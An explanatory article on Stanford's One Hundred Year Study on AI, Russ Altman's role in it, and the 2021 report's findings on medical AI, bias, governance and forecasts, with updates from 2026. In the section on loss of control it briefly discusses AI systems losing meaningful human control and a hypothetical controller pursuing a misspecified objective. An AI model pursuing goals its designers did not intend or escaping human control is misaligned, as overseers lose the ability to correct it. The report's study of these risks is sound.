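# Russ Altman, the AI100 Standing Committee and the 2021 report "Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms"

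## What AI100 is and what Russ Altman did in it

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a project at Stanford University that assesses the state of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. It began in 2014, and its founders intend it to run for at least a century. It issues a report about every five years. The first came out in 2016 and the second in 2021. Smith (2026) reported the third on 10 November 2026 in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

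Russ Altman is a Stanford professor of bioengineering, genetics, medicine and biomedical data science. He uses computing to study how drugs act in the body, especially how a person's genes change the response to a drug. He is also a certified specialist in internal medicine and has chaired the board of scientists that advises the head of the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Russ Altman*, his profile at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI now houses AI100.

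Altman guided AI100 at its start and was its faculty director when its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), appeared. A Study Panel of 17 researchers, which did not include Altman, wrote the report in answer to questions from a Standing Committee on which he sat. This division of work matters to anyone who wants to cite the report for Altman's opinions.

### Origins

AI100 grew out of a smaller study. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with another computer scientist, Bart Selman. In *Reflections and Framing*, the memo that set out the plan for AI100, Horvitz (2014) recalled that the panel worked in three groups, which covered near-term opportunities and concerns, more speculative long-term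 outcomes, and law and ethics. The groups met in February 2009 at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

Horvitz came to think that many of the subjects were too large for a single study. He proposed a hundred-year programme in which each study could build on an archive of the earlier ones. He wanted it to examine, among other questions, how well people had predicted advances in AI. His list of topics also included warfare, crime and the loss of control over very capable machines, but he expected delays in bringing useful systems into hospitals, schools and transport to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

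Horvitz decided that a university would be the most stable host and proposed the idea to colleagues at Stanford early in 2014. Stanford accepted in June. Horvitz listed biomedical informatics, Altman's field, among the strengths that led him to choose Stanford, but his memo does not name the colleagues he approached, so it is unclear whether Altman was one of them. The clearest evidence that Altman helped found AI100 is Schaffhauser's report on the launch, *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years*, which said that a committee of academics would choose the people to carry out the studies and that Altman would initially guide its efforts. Altman can fairly be said to have helped set up AI100, but the idea was Horvitz's, and Horvitz and his wife Mary paid for the work.

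The memo also divided the work among a Standing Committee, a Study Panel and a faculty director. The committee, whose membership rotates, looks after the project as a whole. Every five years it recruits a panel, may give it terms of reference, and afterwards helps publicise the findings. The panel works for about a year and writes the report. The faculty director, a post Altman later took, provides "administrative and programmatic oversight". That description does not give the faculty director a say over a panel's conclusions.

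### The 2016 report

The first committee had seven members, according to UBC News' *Computer science professor helps launch 100-year study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, chaired it. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first Study Panel. He and Grosz later wrote, in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), that the committee had expected to have several years for planning. But within months of the launch in December 2014, public interest in AI had grown so fast that the committee shortened the schedule.

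Stone's panel also had 17 members. After a series of online meetings, they drafted most of the text in a single day at a conference in February 2016 and published it that September as *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The report covers eight areas of city life, including transport, healthcare, education and employment, and looks back 15 years and forward 15 in each. The Standing Committee had instructed the panel to focus on city life, and limited the theme to North America because the timetable was too short to do justice to the rest of the world. The focus on cities also excluded military uses of AI.

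The panel wrote about specialised systems, each built for one kind of task, and left out general intelligence because it considered that much further off. Two years later Grosz and Stone still called a general-purpose AI "science fiction". The panel thought AI could improve the health of millions of people if doctors, nurses and patients came to trust it. It expected AI to replace tasks sooner than whole jobs.

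Newspapers and broadcasters in several countries covered the report, and it helped to shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office. When the prime minister of Finland announced a national AI strategy, he invited Stone to speak. Some readers objected that the panel drew on too few countries and disciplines. Grosz and Stone accepted the criticism and blamed the hurried timetable. By the end of 2018 the committee had added more members from the social sciences and humanities and was designing a more inclusive way of working. AI100 had also started the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field, to cover the long gaps between reports.

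### How the committee and the panel made the 2021 report

The second report took much longer to prepare, and most of the extra time went into deciding what to ask. According to the preface, the committee, which had grown to 13 members by 2021, began with a public call for workshop proposals and received more than 100 from around the world. It funded two workshops, both held in 2019: "Prediction in Practice", on using AI to predict what people will do, and "Coding Caring", on AI in the care of other people. Each workshop led to one of the report's questions, labeled WQ1 and WQ2.

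Next the committee wrote a charge, a document setting out what a panel should examine. The preface dates it to the summer of 2019, though the same page labels it "2020 Charge". The committee drew on the workshops and the AI Index. It asked the panel to look beyond North America at uses of AI that closely affect people, such as loan approvals, criminal sentencing and healthcare.

The committee also added 12 standing questions (SQ1 to SQ12), which the first panel had not had, for later panels to answer again. Horvitz's reasoning was that it takes two points to define a line. The 2016 panel had organised its work by areas of city life that it chose itself, so a comparison five years later would have been rather loose. With fixed questions, a reader can compare answers from 2021 and 2026. The committee also asked the new panel to review the 2016 report and note what had changed and what had not.

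The committee recruited Michael Littman, a professor of computer science at Brown University, to chair the panel. Stone, who by then chaired the Standing Committee, told a student newspaper that the committee invites the chair, who then helps it find the other members (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, 2021). This time they also recruited people from law, political science, sociology and economics. Littman said that almost half the members were social scientists, in an interview for Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Two members, Morgan Currie of Edinburgh and Karen Levy of Cornell, had helped to organise the 2019 workshops.

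The committee thus made a real response to the criticism of 2016 on disciplines, but its response on geography is less clear. It wrote that the panel's members came from diverse home regions, but the report lists 11 of the 17 with a university or company based in the United States, and none with an institution in Africa, South America or mainland Europe.

The panel started work in mid-autumn 2020 and never met in person because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2021, while the report was being written, AIhub (2021) reported on a conference session about AI100 in which Altman took part with fellow committee members Stone and Mary Gray and three of the workshop organisers. Committee members read drafts, and the panel thanked them for comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices". It gave Stone particular credit for finding ways through the differences of opinion inevitable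 in such a mixed group. Three professional writers and editors helped with the text.

The 82-page report came out on 16 September 2021. Twelve days later, Altman, Stone and Littman presented it in two online sessions. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2021) lists the sessions and identifies Altman as faculty director, Stone as chair of the Standing Committee and Littman as lead author.

### What the record credits to Altman

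The report lists Altman as one of the 13 members of the Standing Committee. The panel also thanked him and Jacqueline Tran for their work behind the scenes, saying the two "were deeply and adeptly involved in coordinating the efforts" of committee and panel. This is the only credit in the report that singles him out from the rest of the committee, and it fits the administrative job that Horvitz had outlined in 2014.

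Altman is not among the 17 authors in the recommended citation. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2022), the version they deposited in a public archive a year later, lists the same 17 names and credits the Standing Committee with the questions. The panel also thanked 22 colleagues for help on technical matters "such as the use of AI in healthcare", but Altman is not among them, although that is his own subject.

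Three details leave Altman's role slightly unclear. The report's web page lists the "AI100 Standing Committee and Study Panel" under the heading "Report Authors", which taken literally would make Altman an author, but the formal citation on the same page is more specific and should take precedence. On the day of publication, Stanford HAI also described AI100 as led by Horvitz and Altman. Horvitz had left the Standing Committee in 2019 and Stone was its chair, so "led" probably refers to Horvitz as founder and Altman as faculty director, and doesn't indicate who wrote the report. Finally, the panel introduced its list of 22 advisers with the word "include", so the list may be incomplete, and Altman could have commented on the healthcare pages as a committee member without being named in it.

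He probably spoke up about them. In October 2020, around the time the panel was starting, he and two Stanford colleagues published a policy brief on the lack of geographic representation in the data used to train medical-imaging systems. But this does not show that he wrote any particular sentence in the report.

The parts of the report therefore need separate treatment:

- The answers to the 14 questions, with all their findings and recommendations, belong to the Study Panel. A sentence that begins "Altman's report found" is wrong.
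- The choice of questions, the charge and the choice of Littman belong to the Standing Committee. Altman shares responsibility for them with 12 other people, and no public minutes or votes reveal who wanted what.
- The preface carries the committee's signature, so Altman put his name to it jointly. It deals with the purpose and scope of the study and takes no position on, say, whether hospitals should use a given kind of software.
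- The coordination was his own work, and Tran's.

The only safe evidence of Altman's opinions is what he has said or written under his own name. He is not listed as an author of the report, but that is not evidence that he disagreed with it, and he presented it when it was finished.

### Altman's position since 2021

Altman is still an associate director of HAI. In January 2026 he joined the steering committee of the AI Index as one of six new members (Stanford HAI, 2026). The Index began inside AI100 and is now an independent initiative at HAI (Stanford HAI, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, 2026). The Index's committee also includes Terah Lyons and Toby Walsh, who helped write the 2021 report, and Erik Brynjolfsson and James Manyika, who were on the AI100 Standing Committee with Altman.

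Altman's current role in AI100 is less certain. In April 2026 his personal page, Stanford University's *Russ B. Altman, MD, PhD*, listed "Faculty Director, 100 Year Study of AI (AI100)" among his current posts, separately from his previous service. TEDMED's undated speaker biography, *Russ Altman*, also lists him as faculty director. But when he moderated a seminar on the third report on 18 November 2026, the organisers introduced him only by his professorship and his HAI post, in Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026). Neither kind of evidence is strong, because people are slow to update personal pages and short introductions leave out a great deal. He was probably still faculty director in the spring of 2026, but it is unclear whether he held the post in December.

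It is also unclear whether Altman still sits on the Standing Committee. Its membership rotates, so the 2021 list of 13 members may be out of date, and none of the later announcements shows whether he is still a member. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was an ordinary member in 2021, now chairs the committee, according to AI100.

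## What the 2021 report says about AI in healthcare

The Study Panel expected AI to improve medicine, Altman's own field, but warned that it could leave patients who already get worse care than others even worse off. The report discusses health in several places rather than in a single chapter. Most of the hopeful passages are in the answers on recent advances (SQ2) and opportunities (SQ9), and most of the warnings are in the answer on dangers (SQ10). A workshop question (WQ2) covers physical and emotional care for people in need.

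### What the panel hoped for

By 2021, software that reads medical images had moved from university research into commercial products, according to AI100. The panel listed tools that identify eye and skin disorders and detect cancers. It wrote that some of them "rival the diagnostic abilities of expert pathologists and radiologists". They can also take over tedious work, such as counting the dividing cells in a sample of cancer tissue.

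Risk scores were also spreading. Software computes these numbers from a patient's records to predict an outcome. The panel's main example was the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the record system of the US company Epic and estimates how likely a hospital patient is to get worse. Nurses who see a high score can check on the patient sooner. The panel thought an early warning of shock, for instance, could help prevent a catastrophe.

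Software also had more mundane uses, such as transcribing doctors' notes, reading heart traces, and predicting how long operations would last so that hospitals could schedule them better. It also sharpened MRI images, which let patients spend less time in the scanner. Few hospitals used such tools in 2021, but the panel expected more to adopt them because many of the technologies were already mature in other industries.

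In drug discovery, AI was helping chemists choose which molecules to make in the laboratory. The panel also credited AlphaFold, a system from the company DeepMind, with significant progress in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps in designing the drug. The panel expected much more automation in chemistry and biology.

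The panel wanted software to go through large amounts of clinical data and suggest treatments with their likely side effects, and the clinician and patient to then work out which one suited the patient's life and goals. This arrangement was still largely unproven. The panel admitted that several recent studies, including one on how doctors choose antidepressants, had found that people working with AI often did no better than the AI alone.

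The evidence that patients were already better off was also thin. In its main passage on health, the panel mostly named products and hospitals, and cited no trials of whether patients recovered faster or lived longer. It thought the main obstacles were poor data and the difficulty of fitting software into hospital work, and seldom the algorithms. Worries about malpractice claims and compliance with regulations had also held back adoption.

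### How medical AI fails

The panel described failures of healthcare AI in AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* A company typically builds one system, such as one that predicts patient deterioration, and sells it to many hospitals. The system often works less well on patients unlike those in its training data. Even a difference in how doctors order tests can make it less accurate.

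Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they suspect a serious infection. A model trained on their records will treat the presence of the test as a bad sign, whatever its result. At a second hospital, where every new patient has the test, the same model will raise alarms about people who are fairly well, because the test there doesn't indicate that a doctor suspected an infection.

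The same thing can happen within one hospital as practice changes, so accuracy often declines over time. The COVID-19 pandemic was an extreme case. It changed who came to emergency rooms and when, among other things, and the panel warned that these changes could invalidate models built on older data. Elsewhere in the report, the panel asked whether predictive models should have expiry dates.

Hospitals may not notice the decline. The panel wrote that clinicians and administrators are "not well-equipped to monitor and manage these issues", but did not explain why. One difficulty is that when a nurse responds to an alarm and the patient recovers, the record looks much like that of a false alarm. A hospital therefore needs statistical skill as well as staff time to find out whether its software still works.

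Clinicians alternate between ignoring an AI system and trusting it even when it is wrong. The panel blamed developers and hospitals for giving too little thought to how people would use the software, a concern it traced to the 2016 report. Asking doctors to check every recommendation would not help much, because a busy clinician may not have time at the bedside, as the panel noted in its answer on opportunities.

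In its notes on the 2016 report, the panel describes a less obvious problem. Training a deep learning system, the kind behind most image-reading tools, starts from random numbers. Two versions trained on the same images can be equally accurate on average but diagnose the same patient differently, with pneumonia or an enlarged heart, depending on the starting numbers. The panel thought this arguably violates established medical ethics.

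The response to COVID-19 is the best evidence that such problems matter in practice. AI systems were among the first to detect the outbreak, and many research teams then tried to build tools to help treat patients. AI100 called the result "heartbreaking" because the tools were unfit for clinical use. The panel gave three reasons: good data were hard to share, few people knew both medicine and data science, and the teams were too optimistic. This was an unusually hard test because the disease was new and the teams were rushed, but none of the three reasons is unique to a pandemic.

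### The Optum case

The panel's most detailed example of bias is an algorithm from Optum, a US health-services company. Health systems used it to decide which patients might benefit from extra care. Its designers kept race out of the data, but they had the algorithm predict each patient's future cost to the health system as a measure of how ill the patient was. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same medical needs, AI100 reported.

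In a hypothetical example, a white patient and a Black patient are equally ill. The white patient's care will cost $10,000 next year. The Black patient's will cost $8,200 because they get less treatment, perhaps due to poorer access to doctors. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will give the Black patient the lower score. If the extra care goes to everyone above $9,000, only the white patient gets it. The Black patient would have to become sick enough to cost over $800 more to qualify.

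The algorithm can do this without data on race, using only past bills and visits, because people who have had little care in the past tend to have little in the future. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the lower cost is real and the mistake was to use cost as a proxy for need.

The original study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, was published in *Science* in 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' actual health. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing that disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer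 on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

The panel's account is broadly right but imprecise in two places. It treated Optum as the name of the algorithm, and it called cost a "feature", which usually means an input, when cost was what the algorithm predicted. The second point matters because fixing the algorithm meant choosing a different thing to predict rather than deleting a bad input.

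### Melanoma, and who pays for the average gain

The panel's second example is an algorithm for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It was more accurate than doctors in one study, but its training images came mostly from light-skinned people. Black Americans with melanoma already have a five-year survival rate 17 percentage points lower than white Americans with the disease. Faster diagnosis could narrow that gap, but an algorithm that misses cancers on dark skin or raises false alarms could do these patients more harm than good.

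This is weaker evidence than the Optum case, because the panel wrote only of a "potential" for bias and gave no figures for how the algorithm performed on dark skin. The survival gap shows how much is at stake, but it doesn't show that any algorithm has widened the gap. The panel also suggested, without evidence, that denying care to people missing from the data could contribute to "a loss of human biodiversity".

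The panel concluded from these examples that any gain for the population as a whole "may come at the expense of the most vulnerable". This could mean that vulnerable patients gain less than others, or that they end up worse off than before. The second claim is much stronger, and how well it holds depends on the particular use of AI.

The argument that the algorithm harmed Black patients is most convincing where places are limited. If a programme has room for 100 people and ranks them by cost rather than by need, a sicker Black patient can lose a place to a healthier white one. The panel did not consider whether Black patients also did worse than under whatever method the algorithm replaced.

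A diagnostic tool that works badly on dark skin does little damage if doctors use it only on light skin or treat it as a second opinion. It does harm when they trust it over their own more accurate judgment, and an average can hide that harm. Suppose a tool raises the share of cancers found from 80% to 90% in nine-tenths of patients and lowers it from 70% to 60% in the rest. The overall rate rises from 79% to 87%, although one patient in ten now gets worse care.

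The panel was more optimistic in its answer on recent advances, where it acknowledged that risk scores show "some amount of bias" but found them "exceptionally promising for overall improvements in healthcare". It cited a *Washington Post* article about the Optum algorithm as evidence of the bias. It cited the same article in its answer on dangers, where it called the biases "fundamental". The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, because healthcare can improve overall while getting worse for some people. But they give hospitals little guidance on how much bias to accept.

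The Optum study partly supports the more hopeful passage. Having the risk score predict a different target removed most of the bias, so the harm was not an unavoidable result of using a risk score. But outside researchers had to find the problem first, and the panel itself says hospitals are in a poor position to do that.

### Robots and the care of people in need

The "Coding Caring" workshop behind WQ2 met at Stanford for two days in May 2019. It brought together people from the health and AI industries, designers, and researchers in fields such as bioethics and political theory. The panel answered that AI should support caring relationships, not replace them.

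"Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms" gave many examples of AI supporting people who need care. Phone apps let patients in rural areas monitor chronic wounds from home, and researchers were developing wheelchairs that help children steer around obstacles. In trials, robots had improved the language and social skills of children with autism, who may find a robot's repetitive behaviour comfortable. The panel accepted that some patients might prefer a machine's help with intimate bodily functions because a human helper could embarrass them.

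The report makes two arguments against replacing human caregivers with robots. The first is that care often calls for improvisation, and AI100 judged that robots were poor at interpreting complex situations, though better technology could overcome this. The second follows the ethicist Nel Noddings, for whom caring is a relationship that takes commitment and attention as well as a service that meets a need. On that view, even a robot that did every task perfectly would offer only an illusion of care, and a lonely person who felt cared for would be the victim of a kind of deception. Readers who think the comfort itself is what matters will not find the second argument persuasive.

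The panel also had practical worries about robots in care. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, has a camera and activity sensors that let relatives check on someone who lives alone. This may keep the person safe, but it can give the relatives control over the data. The panel also feared that families and public services would use robots as an excuse to do less, and that human carers' knowledge would disappear.

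The hardest healthcare problem in the 2021 report was the shortage of carers. The panel quoted forecasts that the number of people aged 80 or over would grow from 143 million in 2019 to 426 million in 2050, and that the European Union would be short of 4 million care workers by 2030. It blamed the shortage partly on low pay and low status, and wanted governments and funders to put money into human care. It also called for regulators to approve care technologies before they go on sale. More funding is a reasonable response to the causes of the shortage, but the panel did not estimate how much would be needed. Where the money isn't provided, many people will have to choose between a robot and very little care, and the panel said little about that choice.

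### What the evidence of 2026 adds

AI diagnosis has improved a great deal since 2021. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*, and summarised the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. Microsoft's earlier test, announced in June 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, used only the journal's hard cases, and the physicians had no reference materials.

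This goes well beyond the image-reading tools the panel had in mind, because the system has to decide what to find out next. It also makes the panel's division of labour harder to defend on accuracy alone. If the gap is similar on real wards, a doctor who overrules the software will often make the diagnosis worse. But a simulated case cannot show whether the system will stay accurate as a hospital changes its habits, or whether tired staff will notice a mistake. An overall score also does not show how well the system does for each group of patients, which was the panel's point about melanoma.

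In 2021 the panel listed medical transcription among the tools that few hospitals used. By 2025 many had adopted software that writes clinical notes from a patient's visit, and physicians in several hospital systems reported spending up to 83% less time on notes and feeling less burnt out, according to Stanford HAI. These results don't measure the effect on patients' health.

These findings come from the 2026 AI Index, the first edition with a separate chapter on medicine, to which Altman contributed. The Index is much less positive about the evidence for other clinical tools. It cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half of the studies relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data, so the panel's concern about moving software between hospitals remains largely untested. The panel expected trouble from the gaps and local habits in hospital records,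 which are missing from exam questions that present the relevant facts in order.

The third AI100 report emphasizes topics other than healthcare. None of the 12 key takeaways that Smith lists is about medicine, although a list of headlines is a poor guide to a long report's contents. The closest is on science and cites the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Half of that prize went to two of AlphaFold's developers, so the 2021 panel's optimism about protein structure has held up well. Another takeaway is that existing ethical concerns need "ever more attention", but it does not mention patients.

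## What the 2021 report says about dangers and government, and how its judgments have fared

Outside medicine, the Study Panel's warnings have proved more accurate than its technical forecasts. In 2021 it worried about fake video, the military use of AI and governments that move too slowly, and its successors found problems with all three in 2026. But the panel was wrong to suggest that the method behind most recent progress in AI might soon lose its dominance.

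### The dangers the panel put first

The answer on dangers (SQ10) is mostly about harm that software was already doing. It starts with techno-solutionism, the panel's term for treating AI as a cure for social problems when it is only a tool. One example is a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped in 2018. The tool had learned from the company's past hiring and was biased against women, so an employer who used it to remove human prejudice would have reproduced that prejudice. AI100 also described an audit of a résumé-screening tool, which found that the two factors the tool linked most strongly to success at work were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

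These cases show that hiring software can be biased, but not that it is worse than the managers it would replace, and the panel didn't compare the two. The panel's point about rigidity is stronger, because an automated benefits system may refuse a migrant whose papers don't fit the form, when an official could make an exception.

The panel feared that people would treat probabilities as certainties in policing and sentencing. PredPol, a program developed by the Los Angeles police department and a local university, predicts where and when crimes will happen. The panel cited a 2016 case study of one US city, in which this approach predicted a disproportionate share of crime in areas with more non-white and low-income residents.

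Police records are part of the problem because they show where officers looked as well as where crimes took place. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug use, but the police patrol the first twice as often and so record 200 offences there and 100 in the second. Software that learns from these records will send two-thirds of the patrols to the first district. Next year's records will again show twice as many offences there, so the prediction will look accurate.

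Courts use similar software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. If 100 defendants each have a 60% risk of reoffending, about 40 will not, but a judge who takes the score as a certainty will treat all 100 as future criminals. Designers could have the software show how uncertain each prediction is. AI100 doubted that this would be enough, because nothing guarantees that people will use the extra information sensibly.

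People harmed by such a decision may also find it hard to challenge, since they often can't see the data or the algorithm. Lenders, for instance, can learn something about the risk of a loan from whether the applicant uses a Mac or a PC. The panel pointed out that this is a proxy for wealth, and that using clues that also correlate with race may be illegal, even when they make predictions more accurate.

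The panel's third large worry was disinformation. It wrote that deepfakes (realistic fake videos) and automated accounts used to fake public agreement could make AI "a threat to democracy and a tool for fascism". That is strong language for an answer that names no election or uprising that AI had changed. The closest example is in AI100's *What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, the answer to SQ3, where the panel blamed AI-mediated content on social media for contributing to political unrest and violence. It cited a newspaper article about Facebook in Myanmar, but that case probably had more to do with how software chooses which posts people see than with fake video.

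The narrower fear, that people would stop agreeing on what counts as evidence, has held up well. Smith lists among the 2026 report's takeaways that AI-generated images, audio and video have ended a century-old assumption that recordings are inherently trustworthy.

The one large gap in the 2021 report's answer on dangers is cyberattacks. It discusses criminals and hostile states only as groups that might use AI to manipulate people. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the 2026 panel treated cybersecurity as a major area of risk, and its report noted that AI systems had found serious security flaws in code.

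### Loss of control and human values

In SQ10, the panel spent one sentence on losing control of AI, writing that the implications of "losing meaningful control" become more concerning as systems grow more capable and more embedded in society. In the next sentence, it mentioned research on making AI depend less on explicit objectives, which are easy to misspecify. After one more sentence, on machines that spy and kill at scale, it turned to what it called "subtler dangers at present", which fill the rest of the roughly three-page answer.

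A misspecified objective is a goal that leaves out something its designers care about. The panel's clearest example, in its answer on opportunities (SQ9), is hypothetical software that runs a wind farm. Energy output and maintenance costs are easy to measure, but noise and ecological damage are harder. A controller rewarded only for the first two gains nothing by slowing the turbines at night so that neighbours can sleep. The Optum algorithm had the same kind of fault, because it predicted cost instead of need. The panel took this everyday form of the problem seriously, but it did not ask what would happen if a very capable system pursued the wrong goal and nobody could stop it.

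Yet the answer to SQ3 gives the underlying problem far more prominence. The panel wrote that "perhaps the most inspiring challenge" is to build machines that work smoothly with people and make decisions in line with human values. It thought the usual way of doing AI research could make this harder, because researchers compete on benchmarks, standard tests whose scores cover only what is easy to count. The panel compared this to a result in economics that workers neglect the rest of a job when their employer rewards only the measurable part.

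AI100 also called it naive to think there is a core set of universal values to build into a machine. Societies make different exceptions even to the rule against killing, and some states execute people for murder or for revealing secrets. An AI system would therefore have to learn local norms and adapt as they change.

Independent people would also have to be able to check whether the system's actions were justified, which the panel distinguished from explaining them. A bank's software might accurately report that it refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the refusal could still be unfair or illegal.

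This broad idea of alignment draws heavily on law and social science, which explains why the panel wanted those disciplines involved. It does not address how to tell whether a capable system has the values it appears to have.

In its answer on public opinion (SQ6), the 2021 panel wrote that public understanding was becoming more nuanced and "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears". In 2026 its successors concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Both statements can be true, since films can mislead people about a real danger. But given the later conclusion, the 2021 report's single sentence on loss of control looks like too little.

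### What governments should do

When the panel wrote, governments had made many plans for AI but few laws. More than 60 countries had started national AI initiatives since 2016, according to AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?*, the answer to SQ7. By 2020, 24 countries allowed self-driving vehicles in limited settings, but only Belgium had passed a law on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Companies, governments and other bodies had published at least 117 documents on AI principles in six years. The panel welcomed these documents but thought they were of limited use without oversight and enforcement.

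The panel said law lags behind AI because rules take a long time to write and are hard to change afterwards. In its words, "AI moves quickly and governments move slowly." It wanted regulators to adapt faster and listed several ways to do so. One was regulatory science, the study of how well regulation works, in which the US Food and Drug Administration already invests heavily. Another was to experiment before making rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration does at drone test sites, which send it data and incident reports.

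Panel member Gillian Hadfield and her co-author Jack Clark proposed a third idea, that governments hire private companies as regulators. Such companies might move faster than a ministry, but depending on who chooses them, they might also win customers by being lenient. The panel did not discuss that risk.

The panel also favoured concentrating regulation on the riskiest uses, and named impact assessments as one tool for doing so. These are modelled on the environmental studies that builders carry out before large projects. An agency would work out whom an AI system could harm before putting it to use. AI100 reported that researchers, professional bodies and governments had begun to develop these assessments. It did not say who should carry them out or whether a bad result should stop a project, although whether an assessment protects anyone depends on those details.

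The "Prediction in Practice" workshop, the source of WQ1, gave a reason to start such an assessment before anyone writes code. The panel concluded from it that even small differences in how people define a problem can greatly change the resulting policy. Suppose a county wants fewer defendants to miss their court dates. It will use a prediction to decide who gets a reminder and a bus ticket if it defines the problem as forgetfulness and poor transport, but it may use the same prediction, with no change in accuracy, to decide who stays in jail if it defines the problem as flight from justice.

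The other lesson was that a tool has to fit the institution that uses it. AI100 found that the most successful systems "are not dropped into place", and warned that a state or region may impose goals that local decision-makers don't share. Fitting a tool to an institution takes long work with the staff and the people affected. The need for this fit also limits what a general law on AI can achieve, since lawmakers cannot foresee how every courthouse will use a score.

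The European Union (EU) has gone furthest in trying to write such a law. The panel called it the most active government body in proposing concrete rules, though its answer on government discussed a plan from April 2021 and mentioned the draft law of the same month only in a footnote. The EU adopted that law, the AI Act, in 2024, but many of its main duties do not yet apply. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for police and courts. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026), so even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the draft.

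The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude pictures of people. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The 2021 panel had already described the use of deepfakes for "revenge porn". The EU can evidently update its rules, as the panel wanted, but it has also used that ability to postpone the harder ones.

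International agreement looks further away than it did in 2021, when the panel hoped some coordination could ease the rivalry between countries that want to dominate AI. The 2026 panel found governance fragmented, with little consensus between states and more and more talk of national security.

It concludes just as starkly that military AI has gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to a transformative force in active conflicts. This exaggerates the contrast a little because, according to the 2021 report, dozens of countries had for decades operated limited autonomous weapons, such as guns that defend ships against incoming attacks. The earlier panel also thought that armed forces would inevitably use AI more, and it was right. It took no side on whether to ban autonomous weapons, as many smaller countries wanted and the United States and Russia did not.

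The 2021 panel also urged researchers to include the public in the conversation about AI, not just educate people. Its successors concluded that the public has still had little say. Some people in the United States have made themselves heard through ballot measures instead. Constantin reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 such measures in early November 2026.

### Three forecasts from 2021

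In its answer to SQ5, the panel judged that AI was still far from fully general. It saw progress, though, and rightly identified the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, as a promising route to more general systems. A transformer can learn by guessing the missing words in a text, so people don't have to label the examples by hand. But the panel thought AI lacked common sense, including a grasp of cause and effect and an ability to see analogies. It expected systems to remain "very far from human abilities" unless they became more tightly coupled to the physical world.

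That was a fair description of AI in 2021 but a poor guide to the next five years. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who chaired the 12-member panel of 2026, said that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that several models, all without robot bodies, matched or beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. Scores on one important programming test rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year.

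Their abilities were still uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Whether such systems count as "fully general" depends on the definition, but the panel clearly overestimated how much contact with the physical world they would need.

The second forecast did worse. SQ12 is about whether engineers should build human knowledge into AI or let general methods learn from data. The panel answered that general methods were running into limits, including a shortage of computing power and data, and that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". It expected researchers to go back to designing more specialised parts by hand. Instead, deep learning became more dominant. The 2026 panel credited the main advances of the past five years to scaling, or building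 systems with ever more computing power and data. The 2021 panel had hedged with "may" and added that progress would also need faster processors and bigger data.

The third judgment, in SQ3, was that independent mathematical discovery remained an open challenge, which was correct in 2021. The panel described one milestone toward this, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-level score of 35 points in 2025. It did not meet the exact terms of the challenge, which required proofs that a computer could check, because it wrote its answers in ordinary language.

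AI soon produced results in research mathematics too. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

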